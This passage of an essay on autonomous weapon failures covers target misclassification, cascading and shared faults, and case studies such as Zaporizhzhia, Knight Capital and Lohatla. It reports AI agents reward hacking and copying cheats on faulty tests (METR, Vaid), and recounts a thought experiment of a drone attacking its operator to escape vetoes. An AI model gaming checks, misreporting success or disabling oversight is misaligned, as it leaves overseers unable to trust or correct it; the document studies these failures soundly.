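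A change of country can have the same effect as a change of angle. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, first trained its recogniser on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, analysts tried to track refugees with it, but it was not useful until the training data included satellite images of Ukraine. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, uses this case in a 2026 report to argue that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to catch such failures as they happen. The case only partly supports that argument, because Maven's users did notice the failure. They had time to collect new pictures because they were tracking refugees, not firing weapons, and the users of a munition that dives on its first match would not have that time.

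Some failures are obvious. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 demonstration in which an executive of a military sensor company presented an algorithm that he said could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. His own video showed it marking a person walking through a car park and a tree as identical targets. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a United Nations report on such errors, is more worried about those that testing misses. If testers know that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people, and no test included radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt the result until after the attack.

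An opponent can also create an unfamiliar scene on purpose. Popular Science describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition program classified the apple as an iPod. Such a label costs almost nothing and would not fool a human observer.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a recogniser that works as well in the field as in testing can choose mostly wrong targets. Suppose a munition searches a district containing 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are enemy tanks, and its recogniser correctly classifies 99 per cent of tanks and 99 per cent of other vehicles. It would identify about 110 vehicles as tanks, and about 100 of those identifications would be wrong.

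| | Vehicles in the district | Classified as "tank" |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks | 10 | 9.9 |
| Other vehicles | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.8 |

The recogniser's makers could truthfully advertise it as 99 per cent accurate, but only about 10 of the roughly 110 vehicles it would label as tanks are tanks. The chance that any one match is correct is 9.9/109.8, or 9 per cent. If the munition meets vehicles in random order and attacks the first match, it will hit something other than a tank about ten times in eleven.

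Misclassifying 1 per cent of the 9,990 other vehicles produces about 100 false matches, while finding 99 per cent of the 10 tanks produces only about 10 correct ones. For nine in ten matches to be correct, the recogniser could misclassify only about one ordinary vehicle in 9,000, while still finding 99 per cent of the tanks. Requiring a match in several frames helps less than it might seem to, because a crane that looks like a tank in one frame will probably look like a tank in the next.

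The choice of search area makes a bigger difference. If half the vehicles along a stretch of front that civilians have left are enemy tanks, 99 per cent of the same software's matches would be correct. The officer who draws the search box therefore has as much influence over the error rate as the engineers do. Moving the box from the front line to a town behind it can lose that accuracy, even if the weapon stays the same. Accuracy figures from a test range require the same caution, because testers usually put out many targets and few tractors.

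### Objectives met in letter only

A recogniser only has to label things correctly, but other learned systems have a goal and work out for themselves how to reach it. These systems can also err by satisfying the wording of the goal while defeating its purpose.

Suppose a commander wants to keep a mountain road open for a supply column, and enemy vehicles are using the road. Engineers train a group of drones in a simulator, awarding a point for each enemy vehicle they destroy on the road. The drones score highest by waiting at the narrowest bend, where vehicles slow down and are easy to hit. They identify every vehicle correctly and attack only legitimate targets, but after they destroy twenty vehicles, the wrecks block the road.

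This overlaps with faulty logic, because the people who wrote the scoring rule left something out, but nobody wrote "attack at the bend". The model learned that tactic by trial and error in training, so a reviewer reading the scoring rule would have to imagine the tactic to spot the problem. Engineers can subtract points for wrecks on the road, but retraining will then produce whatever tactic scores best under the new rule, which may be what the commander wanted or something else nobody thought of.

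Researchers have measured this behaviour in AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR looked for runs in which an agent got a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. OpenAI's o3 did so in about 30 per cent of runs on one set of research engineering tasks, but in under 1 per cent on a broader set of software tasks. METR suspected that the rates differed because the agent could see the scoring code in the first set. When METR asked models about such tricks, the models answered that users would not want them. The fault therefore wasn't a failure to understand the purpose of the task, which suggests that better comprehension alone will not make a machine follow a commander's intent.

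The rates METR measured don't transfer to weapons. The agents in its tests could write files, run programs and interfere with the software that graded them. A V2U's recogniser can only output boxes and scores, so it can't deceive a grader or alter a plan. The tests are more relevant to weapons in which software plans towards a goal, such as the Russian freelancers' swarm with its onboard language model. Even there, the rate would depend on the shortcuts available in the mission, which would be very different from those in a coding task. The finding that a model can understand an instruction, violate its intent and report success still applies. Agents working together can also copy this behaviour from each other.

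### The drone that "killed its operator"

The most famous story of a weapon pursuing points against its operator's intent describes a simulation that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator could veto each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the vetoes kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the vetoes.

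The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, included the story in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (2023). News outlets around the world reported that the simulation had really been run, though even in that version the operator was simulated and no one died. In early June Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, which the Air Force had never run. The Air Force also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

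Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, and the reasoning is consistent. If destroying sites earns points and obedience earns none, a drone can score more by removing the veto. But a drone could learn this in training only if someone had programmed the simulator to include an operator it could attack and to stop the vetoes when the operator died. Someone describing a thought experiment can simply assume both conditions. The story is a reasonable warning about scoring rules, but it is not evidence of how a real drone has behaved.

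### Orders in ordinary words

A language model could spare officers from writing scoring rules and search boxes. The officer would type an order in plain English, and the model would translate it into a form the weapon's software can execute, with fields for the area, time, target class and action. This would be convenient, but errors could then arise in the model's translation instead of in the officer's rules.

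The word "hold" has several meanings in military orders. "Hold the crossing" means to defend it, by force if necessary, while "hold at the crossing" means to stop there. In US air defence, "weapons hold" means to fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. A model that confuses the first meaning with the last will either leave the crossing undefended or open fire when it should not. Grammar can also make an order ambiguous. "Do not attack trucks or buses carrying civilians" could protect every truck, or only trucks with civilians in them. A soldier who was unsure would ask. A model can be built to ask too, but if it settles on one reading, it will fill in a valid form, which the weapon's software will accept without an error message.

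An order also depends on context that nobody writes down because everyone involved already knows it. US Air Force experiments in 2025 offer evidence of how models handle such context. AI tools drew up courses of action for planners, and some were not viable. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, so they are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives an example from Major General Robert Claude. A tool might match an infrared-guided weapon to a suitable target but fail to account for cloudy weather.

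These tools proposed plans that met the stated conditions but missed one that any experienced planner would have assumed. Claude expected later versions to take such factors into account, and he was probably right about the weather, since a developer can add a forecast to the model's inputs. It is harder to supply what only one unit knows, such as that the farmer on the next hill moves his tractor at dawn. Claude also said that for the foreseeable future a person would still have to check that the plans were viable.

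One simple protection is to make the model repeat the order in explicit terms, as radio operators do, before anything launches. For example, it might reply, "I will attack trucks, except those carrying civilians, until 16:00." If the model has misinterpreted the order, the officer can see the error at once. This works much less well when the officer forgot to state a condition, because the repeated order will lack it too and the officer may overlook it again.

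### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On the morning of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Officials said it had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars. By the evening they had counted two dead and nine injured, according to Holovne v Ukraini's *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). The final death toll was three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who died in hospital, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

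The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that struck the city, and most of what is publicly known comes from that investigation. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model made largely of foam and plywood. Bondar's report, which predates the strike, describes an earlier guidance system for the Molniya in which an operator locked on to a target and software followed a moving, high-contrast object without classifying it. The new version was supposed to find its own target. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia was using it "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*).

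Investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and pick out a propane tank there by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station. It hit a wall and exploded short of its target, scattering shrapnel, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that the civilians nearby were sheltering.

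Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence most fully. Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. They found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The data on the computer was not encrypted, so the experts could see stored images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course. They also examined code that, they said, showed which kinds of objects the system had been trained to recognise and attack.

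This is fairly good evidence that nobody was steering. A drone on a fibre-optic cable also flies without an antenna or radio signals, but it trails the cable behind it, and these accounts don't mention one. A drone that only flew to fixed coordinates would not need a camera or a computer that costs several hundred dollars.

The evidence about what this drone was looking for is weaker. The Times photographed the computers from two other drones, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the article. Some drones in the attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so they would have been much easier to study. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that one intercepted Molniya carried an extra detonation circuit, meant to destroy it when somebody opened the cover. The assumption that drones launched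 together ran the same software is reasonable but unconfirmed, and most of the people who make this assumption work for one side in the war.

On this evidence, the strike missed because of a guidance error. Nobody has reported that the drone misidentified the building or the people beside it as a propane tank. It crashed somewhere other than its destination, which could also have happened to a drone with no recogniser.

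The reason the drone missed is unknown, and a wrong inference may have contributed. The recogniser might have matched something on the building, and the drone might then have flown straight at it. From the street, that would look the same as a miss with any other cause. A log of the recogniser's boxes and scores from the last few seconds would probably show whether this happened, if the drone kept one and it survived the explosion, but no such log is public.

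It is just as unclear how far the result departed from what the Russian operators wanted. They didn't choose the wall, but they had sent an explosive drone to a city petrol station in the morning to blow up a tank of gas, and a perfect hit could have killed as many people or more. Whether the deaths were an unintended engagement in the American sense depends on what the operators would have accepted, which they have not said. Legal responsibility for the deaths is a separate question.

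Bondar called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, though casualties can include the wounded. That report describes an incident in May 2025 that better fits a wrong inference. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then began coordinated attacks. If the drones were supposed to hit only military targets, their software drew the wrong conclusion from the camera images, but if they were ordered to attack any crowd of vehicles they came across, it worked as intended. Bondar does not say how anyone knew what the original plan was, and without the plan there is no way to tell which it was.

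## How one fault spreads through a weapon and a fleet

The public account of the seven V2U drones that reportedly left their mission in May 2025 fits two kinds of failure. If all seven ran the same model, each could have made the same error in processing its own camera images, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Or one drone could have made the error and sent it to the others as a target report, which would be a cascade.

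A cascade can also happen inside a single weapon, because the software processes a camera image in several stages before it triggers an explosion, and each stage uses the output of the one before.

### One false detection

Suppose an army sends a group of armed drones to find enemy armoured vehicles in farmland. One drone's infrared camera picks up a metal shed that the sun has warmed all day. The shed is about as long and as warm as an armoured vehicle with its engine running. The detector gives it a score of 0.62, just over the threshold of 0.6.

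Tracking software then combines detections from successive frames into one track with a position and a speed. The drone's estimate of its own position drifts by a metre or two, and the tracker registers this error as movement of the shed, which now appears to move at walking pace. The classifier uses the track as well as the picture. A warm object of that length moving across open ground is very probably a vehicle, so the score rises to 0.85.

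The software that assigns weapons receives a list entry with the words "armoured vehicle", a set of coordinates and a speed, but not the original 0.62. It picks the nearest drone with a missile, and that drone flies to the coordinates, detects a warm object and fires. Detecting a warm object is a poor final check, because there was certain to be something warm at those coordinates.

Damage assessment software compares pictures from before and after the strike, but it does not recheck whether the target was an armoured vehicle. If the shed has collapsed, the software records a destroyed armoured vehicle. If half the shed is still standing and hot, the software records that the vehicle survived and requests a second missile.

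The record then goes into the shared picture, the common map of targets that all the drones and their headquarters use. Armoured vehicles seldom travel alone, so the designers may have programmed the group to lower its detection threshold near a confirmed one. If so, the drones are more likely to mistake the farm's three other sheds for vehicles too.

A shared picture can also make weak evidence look strong, because the software may count the same report more than once. Suppose 1 in 100 warm objects in the district is an armoured vehicle, and an armoured vehicle is 20 times as likely as any other warm object to produce a match. One match raises the chance that the object is an armoured vehicle from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. If a second drone relays the first drone's report and the software counts it as a new sighting, the calculated chance rises to about 80 per cent, though no camera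 has taken a new image of the object. Counting the report a third time raises it to nearly 99 per cent.

People can also spread a fault. Arthur Holland Michel gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers who act on the rating might not know it was wrong, and in a fast-moving fight they might not have time to check it. A false missile track spread in a similar way in 2003, when it led a Patriot crew to make its battery ready.

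### Damage potential

How much harm a false detection causes depends on the weapon that acts on it. Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do if it fails, before someone corrects it or it stops by itself. This depends on the warhead, the type of target, the speed of attack, the amount of ammunition, the area the weapon can reach, and the time between failure and correction. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

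Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. Two exist, the American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy, and two are hypothetical drones that could return to base and fly again.

| Weapon | Who or what selects the radar | Time in the air | Possible wrong attacks per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Crew, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | 1 |
| Harpy loitering munition | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | 1 |
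| Semi-autonomous drone | Operator, for each attack | Hours | 1 for each mistaken approval |
| Fully autonomous drone | The weapon | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

All four could use the same seeker and targeting software, and that software could mistake a civilian transmitter for an enemy radar. A HARM will hit the transmitter only if it lies within the seeker's narrow view during a short flight, and the crew can then stop firing HARMs. A Harpy flies for two and a half hours, so it is much more likely to come across the transmitter. Its crew can stop launching more, but may be unable to recall the ones already in the air.

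The semi-autonomous drone searches as widely as a Harpy, but it sends its findings to an operator, possibly with a picture, and waits for approval before attacking. The fully autonomous drone can attack one wrong transmitter after another until it runs out of missiles. Scharre leaves supervised drones out of this comparison, but one would fall between the two, since it keeps attacking until an operator stops it.

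At launch, a HARM crew can consider whether a particular radar stands next to a block of flats, while a Harpy crew can only judge the likely effects of attacking radars somewhere in the area.

A drone that has stopped obeying orders can do harm without firing. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, with comparing such a drone to a mad guard dog. Friendly troops would have to avoid the drone's area as they would a minefield, though the area could be much larger.

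Scharre gives no formula, but his variables imply an upper limit on the number of wrong attacks. If a weapon carries *A* missiles, attacks *r* times a minute and keeps failing for *T* minutes before someone corrects it, then:

wrong attacks per weapon ≤ the smaller of *A* and *r* × *T*

Take 50 drones with four missiles each. They attack once every five minutes, and their operators correct the fault after ten minutes. Each drone has time for two attacks, which makes 100 for the fleet. With no correction each drone fires all four missiles, for a total of 200. (The formula allows a drone five minutes to line up its first attack. One that was ready to fire when the fault began could manage one more.)

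The drones run out of missiles after 20 minutes, so a correction that takes longer than that prevents no attacks. Before then, each minute sooner that the operators correct the fault prevents up to ten attacks. Loading two missiles per drone instead of four would also limit the total to 100 attacks, even if nobody noticed the fault. Two hundred Harpies already in the air could, at worst, make as many attacks as 50 uncorrected drones, although each Harpy can attack only once.

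The limit is a worst case, because a drone would reach it only by finding something to attack by mistake every five minutes, and over open sea it might find nothing. It is a limit on attacks, not deaths. Multiplying by 50 assumes that every drone fails at the same time, which would be very unlikely if their faults were unrelated.

### The same fault in every weapon

An army might have 1,000 weapons, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the causes are unrelated, such as a cracked lens on one weapon and a loose wire on another, an average of one weapon fails each day. If the only cause is a flaw in software that all 1,000 share, and it makes all of them fail on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but no weapons fail on the other days.

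| On any given day | Unrelated faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

The fleet with the shared fault will usually have the better record. Its crews would go nearly three years, on average, without seeing a failure, then see 1,000 at once. Crews whose weapons have unrelated faults would see a failure on most days and learn what to watch for. A clean record over a year or two is therefore weak evidence that a fleet of identical weapons is safe.

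Real fleets fall between these extremes because a shared flaw usually needs a condition to trigger it. Patriot batteries in 1991 had the same clock error, but only those that had run for about 20 hours or more would lose track of a Scud. Weapons launched together are likely to encounter such conditions together, since they fly in the same weather over the same ground, often with the same orders.

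A common cause can also defeat backups. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, which had protection against earthquakes, power cuts and floods. In March 2011 one earthquake cut its power supply and raised a wave of more than 40 feet, which came over the 30-foot flood wall and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators. Similarly, a drone's camera and infrared sensor might each misidentify one object in 100. If their errors are independent, they will agree on a wrong answer at most once in 10,000 objects. If they misidentify the same objects, they could agree on a wrong answer once in 100.

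An advantage of identical weapons is that engineers who find a flaw in one can correct it in all of them. However, the update that makes the correction can also introduce a new fault into every weapon.

### Knight Capital's faulty update

A failed update cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and the details here come from its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC 2013).

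Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the program. This left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was complete, but the programmers did not retest it.

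In July 2012 Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending out small orders. One part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached Power Peg. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second.

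While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. New orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, so the attempted repair spread the fault from one server to all eight.

A fleet of drones could not attack 1,500 times a second, but it could fail in a similar way. Knight's program never received the message that an order was complete, just as a weapon might never receive a damage report and go on attacking a target it had already destroyed. A weapon eventually runs out of missiles, but Knight's program had no equivalent limit. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the account to anything that could stop the orders. Managers could see the total growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen lagged behind events and did not display the limit. The loss therefore depended almost entirely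 on how long staff took to stop the program.

The trouble began on the one server that differed from the others. Variety protects a fleet only if someone has planned for it. If half a group of drones has last month's software, for example, the old version might interpret a message code as "friendly" while the new version interprets it as "hostile".

### The gun at Lohatla

A low limit on ammunition would have helped little at Lohatla, a South African army training centre, on 12 October 2007. *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defence minister's statement to parliament a few days later, gives the official account. Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at targets on the ground. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all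 the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the row in under a second, too fast for any supervisor to halt it. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

Whether software played any part in it is disputed. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described a "wildly swinging, computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines. Within days ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported that the military was investigating a possible software fault. It quoted Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air defence artillery in the mid-1990s. Young said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials, and he suspected a combination of bad software and missing safeguards.

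Lekota's statement contradicts much of the early press coverage. He said the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in place. In January 2008, a board of inquiry reported that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that a separate police investigation also ruled out software and negligence.

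Young still thought there had been negligence. He said that end-stops, which physically keep a gun from turning past a set arc, seemed to have been missing. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, made a similar point when he demanded that the government release the board's report, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*. Both they and the board could be right, because if a broken part made the gun swing, missing stops would explain why it swung so far.

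The mechanical explanation is more likely, given the two investigations and the fact that the gun was in manual mode. Even if software did contribute, the gun was not choosing targets, so Lohatla is poor evidence about autonomous weapons in the strict sense, but better evidence about faults shared by guns of the same type. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

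A fault can be common in a fleet and still not show up in a full day of live firing. If the army had picked its eight guns at random, there would have been an 87 per cent chance that at least one had a sheared pin. Yet two days before the accident, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble.

### Cheating among AI agents

The faults at Knight and Lohatla were already in the equipment. AI agents that work together can also pick up bad behaviour from one another, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how easily this happens in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent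 could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that contained each teammate's code and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

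Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file copied it. Vaid offers two explanations. An "accepted" label may work as permission, and the file also contains a method that passes the test, which no honest solution could do. The second would explain why so many agents copied rejected cheats.

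Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Nothing in these networks carried an "accepted" label. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. The share was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 per cent. In a separate team experiment, warnings were much less effective if they came after the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 per cent copied one already marked as accepted in the record.

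A group of weapons with language models on board might keep a shared log of strikes. If the damage assessment software recorded the shed as a destroyed vehicle, the log would show the other models a successful attack. Vaid recommends that systems label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Similarly, a weapon could record a kill only after a separate sensor confirms what the target was.

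These figures support only limited conclusions, because all the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. The effect also varied a lot between models. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A simple image recogniser that doesn't take in other drones' reports cannot copy them.

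### Do people make more varied mistakes?

Vaid compares the agents with people, who also break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. The comparison complicates one of Scharre's reasons for keeping people involved in decisions to fire, which is that humans "tend to be idiosyncratic". One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

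The part of this claim about machines has good support. Copies of an image recogniser will normally give the same answer to the same picture. Language models have some randomness in their answers, but even their errors are strongly related. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the errors of copies of the same model on 50 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula converts a correlation *ρ* among *N* forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

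*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In the experiment, a market of ten honest copies was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single copy.

Buying different models only partly reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. On another set, where chance would give 13 per cent, two models of average accuracy agreed about 54 per cent of the time when both were wrong if they had the same company and design, and about 40 per cent if both differed. Using different companies and designs therefore removed only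 about a third of the agreement above chance. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as models improve.

Some of the high correlations mean less than they seem to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But it measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two unconnected forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have a correlation of exactly 1. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that such findings depend on what the researcher counts as independence and on which models and questions are in the sample. Difficult questions also produce shared errors, because almost all models and people get them wrong.

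There is much less evidence about people. Kim and Garg's paper cites a study in which language models' answers to creative tasks were far more alike than people's, but creative variety isn't the same as variety in mistakes. Supporting the claim would require testing soldiers and target recognisers on the same pictures, and none of this work does that.

Scharre's argument also depends on people observing independently. A thousand gunners given the same wrong map reference will all shell the wrong place. On the Vincennes, several crew members reported that the climbing airliner was descending, and one reconstruction in *Machine Failing* traces their shared error to a single track number that the computer had reassigned. Operators who approve targets from the same computer-generated picture can likewise share the computer's errors.

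The claim is therefore probably right when it compares identical weapons with soldiers who each observe a target separately. It is much weaker for operators who all see the same classification on their screens. To benefit from differences between its operators, an army would have to give them some information that had not come through the weapon's software.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

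In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned. They are also tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. He called these accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they follow from the way the system is built.

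His main example, which Scharre retells, was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck, and its indicator light failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck one. Each fault was minor, but the combination was very hard to understand from the control room.

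Perrow also doubted that an organisation could combine the two kinds of management he thought such systems need. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time for discussion, while complexity requires decisions by the people on the spot, who understand the equipment.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations argue that some organisations operate complicated and dangerous equipment safely. Their examples include the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and its submarines, which have excellent safety records. In these organisations, senior officers defer to whoever knows most about a problem, crews study small failures before they become large ones, and authority moves between the centre and the front line as the situation requires. Experienced operators can sometimes bypass a procedure when following it would be dangerous.

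This is a serious answer to Perrow, but it does not apply well to an autonomous weapon in flight. The Navy's method relies on people who notice trouble and act while it is happening, and nobody can do that for a munition without a radio link. *Machine Failing* adds that many of the military studies looked at work such as non-combat flying, where safety did not have to compete with other goals. The method is more useful before and after launch. When a maintenance crew reports one sheared pin and the army then inspects the other 47 guns, both are doing what these researchers recommend.

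Perrow's theory has a weakness too, because it's very hard to refute. Anything with a small but constant chance of failure will almost certainly fail if people use it for long enough. The theory doesn't predict how often failures will happen, so decades without an accident don't count against it, and it does little to help a general decide whether a particular weapon is too dangerous to use.

The cases don't settle the argument. Knight Capital looks like one of Perrow's accidents, since a forgotten function, a relocated counter, a reused setting and a missed server combined in a way nobody had foreseen. But it looks equally like an organisational failure, because the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it. The accident at Lohatla doesn't support either side very well if one broken connection made the gun swing.

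Perrow's advice for the most dangerous systems was to "live and die with their risks, shut them down, or radically redesign them". A redesign could loosen the coupling between the stages of an attack. For example, shared target reports could expire after a few minutes, or a drone could need a fresh detection from a different kind of sensor before attacking the same place twice. Either rule might have saved the farmer's other sheds, but it would also let some real armoured vehicles escape, which a commander under attack may not accept.

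## Escalation between opposing automated forces

An army can make its own weapons less dependent on one another, but it does not control how an enemy's weapons respond to them. When two automated forces meet, each side's actions become inputs to the other's systems, so a cascade can pass back and forth between them even if neither has a fault.

Suppose two countries claim the same strait and patrol it with armed drone boats. Country A's boats point a targeting radar at any vessel that comes within two kilometres, as a warning. Country B's boats treat a targeting radar as the start of an attack and fire at its source. Country A's boats return fire at the shooter and any vessel travelling with it. Both governments want to hold the strait without starting a fight, and their planners have programmed the boats only to respond to threats. Then a current carries one of B's boats within two kilometres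 of one of A's, and in less than a minute the patrols are sinking each other without an order from either government.

Every program in this example follows its specification, and each specification looks reasonable on its own. Neither country could easily have tested how the two interact, because both keep their rules secret. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that because of this secrecy, opposing military AI systems will probably first interact in a live crisis.

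### The flash crash of 2010

There is no well-documented military case of escalation between opposing automated forces, so writers on the subject usually use the stock market as an example. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then recovered within minutes. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the fall in the Dow Jones index at over 9 per cent in five minutes, and the losses at about $1 trillion. Prices had already fallen earlier that day, so the percentage probably includes some of those losses.

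Two American regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their findings that September. They traced the crash to an investor who was selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, which rise and fall with the S&P 500 share index, to protect a holding of shares. The investor chose a program over a person to manage the sale. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

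High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought many of these contracts and resold them, often to each other. Each resale added to the trading volume, and the selling program sold faster as volume rose. It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in those 13 minutes all investors reducing their holdings sold a net 80,000 contracts, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. Other traders had to absorb the difference. Meanwhile, outstanding buy orders for a large fund that tracks the same index fell to a quarter of the morning's level as buyers withdrew.

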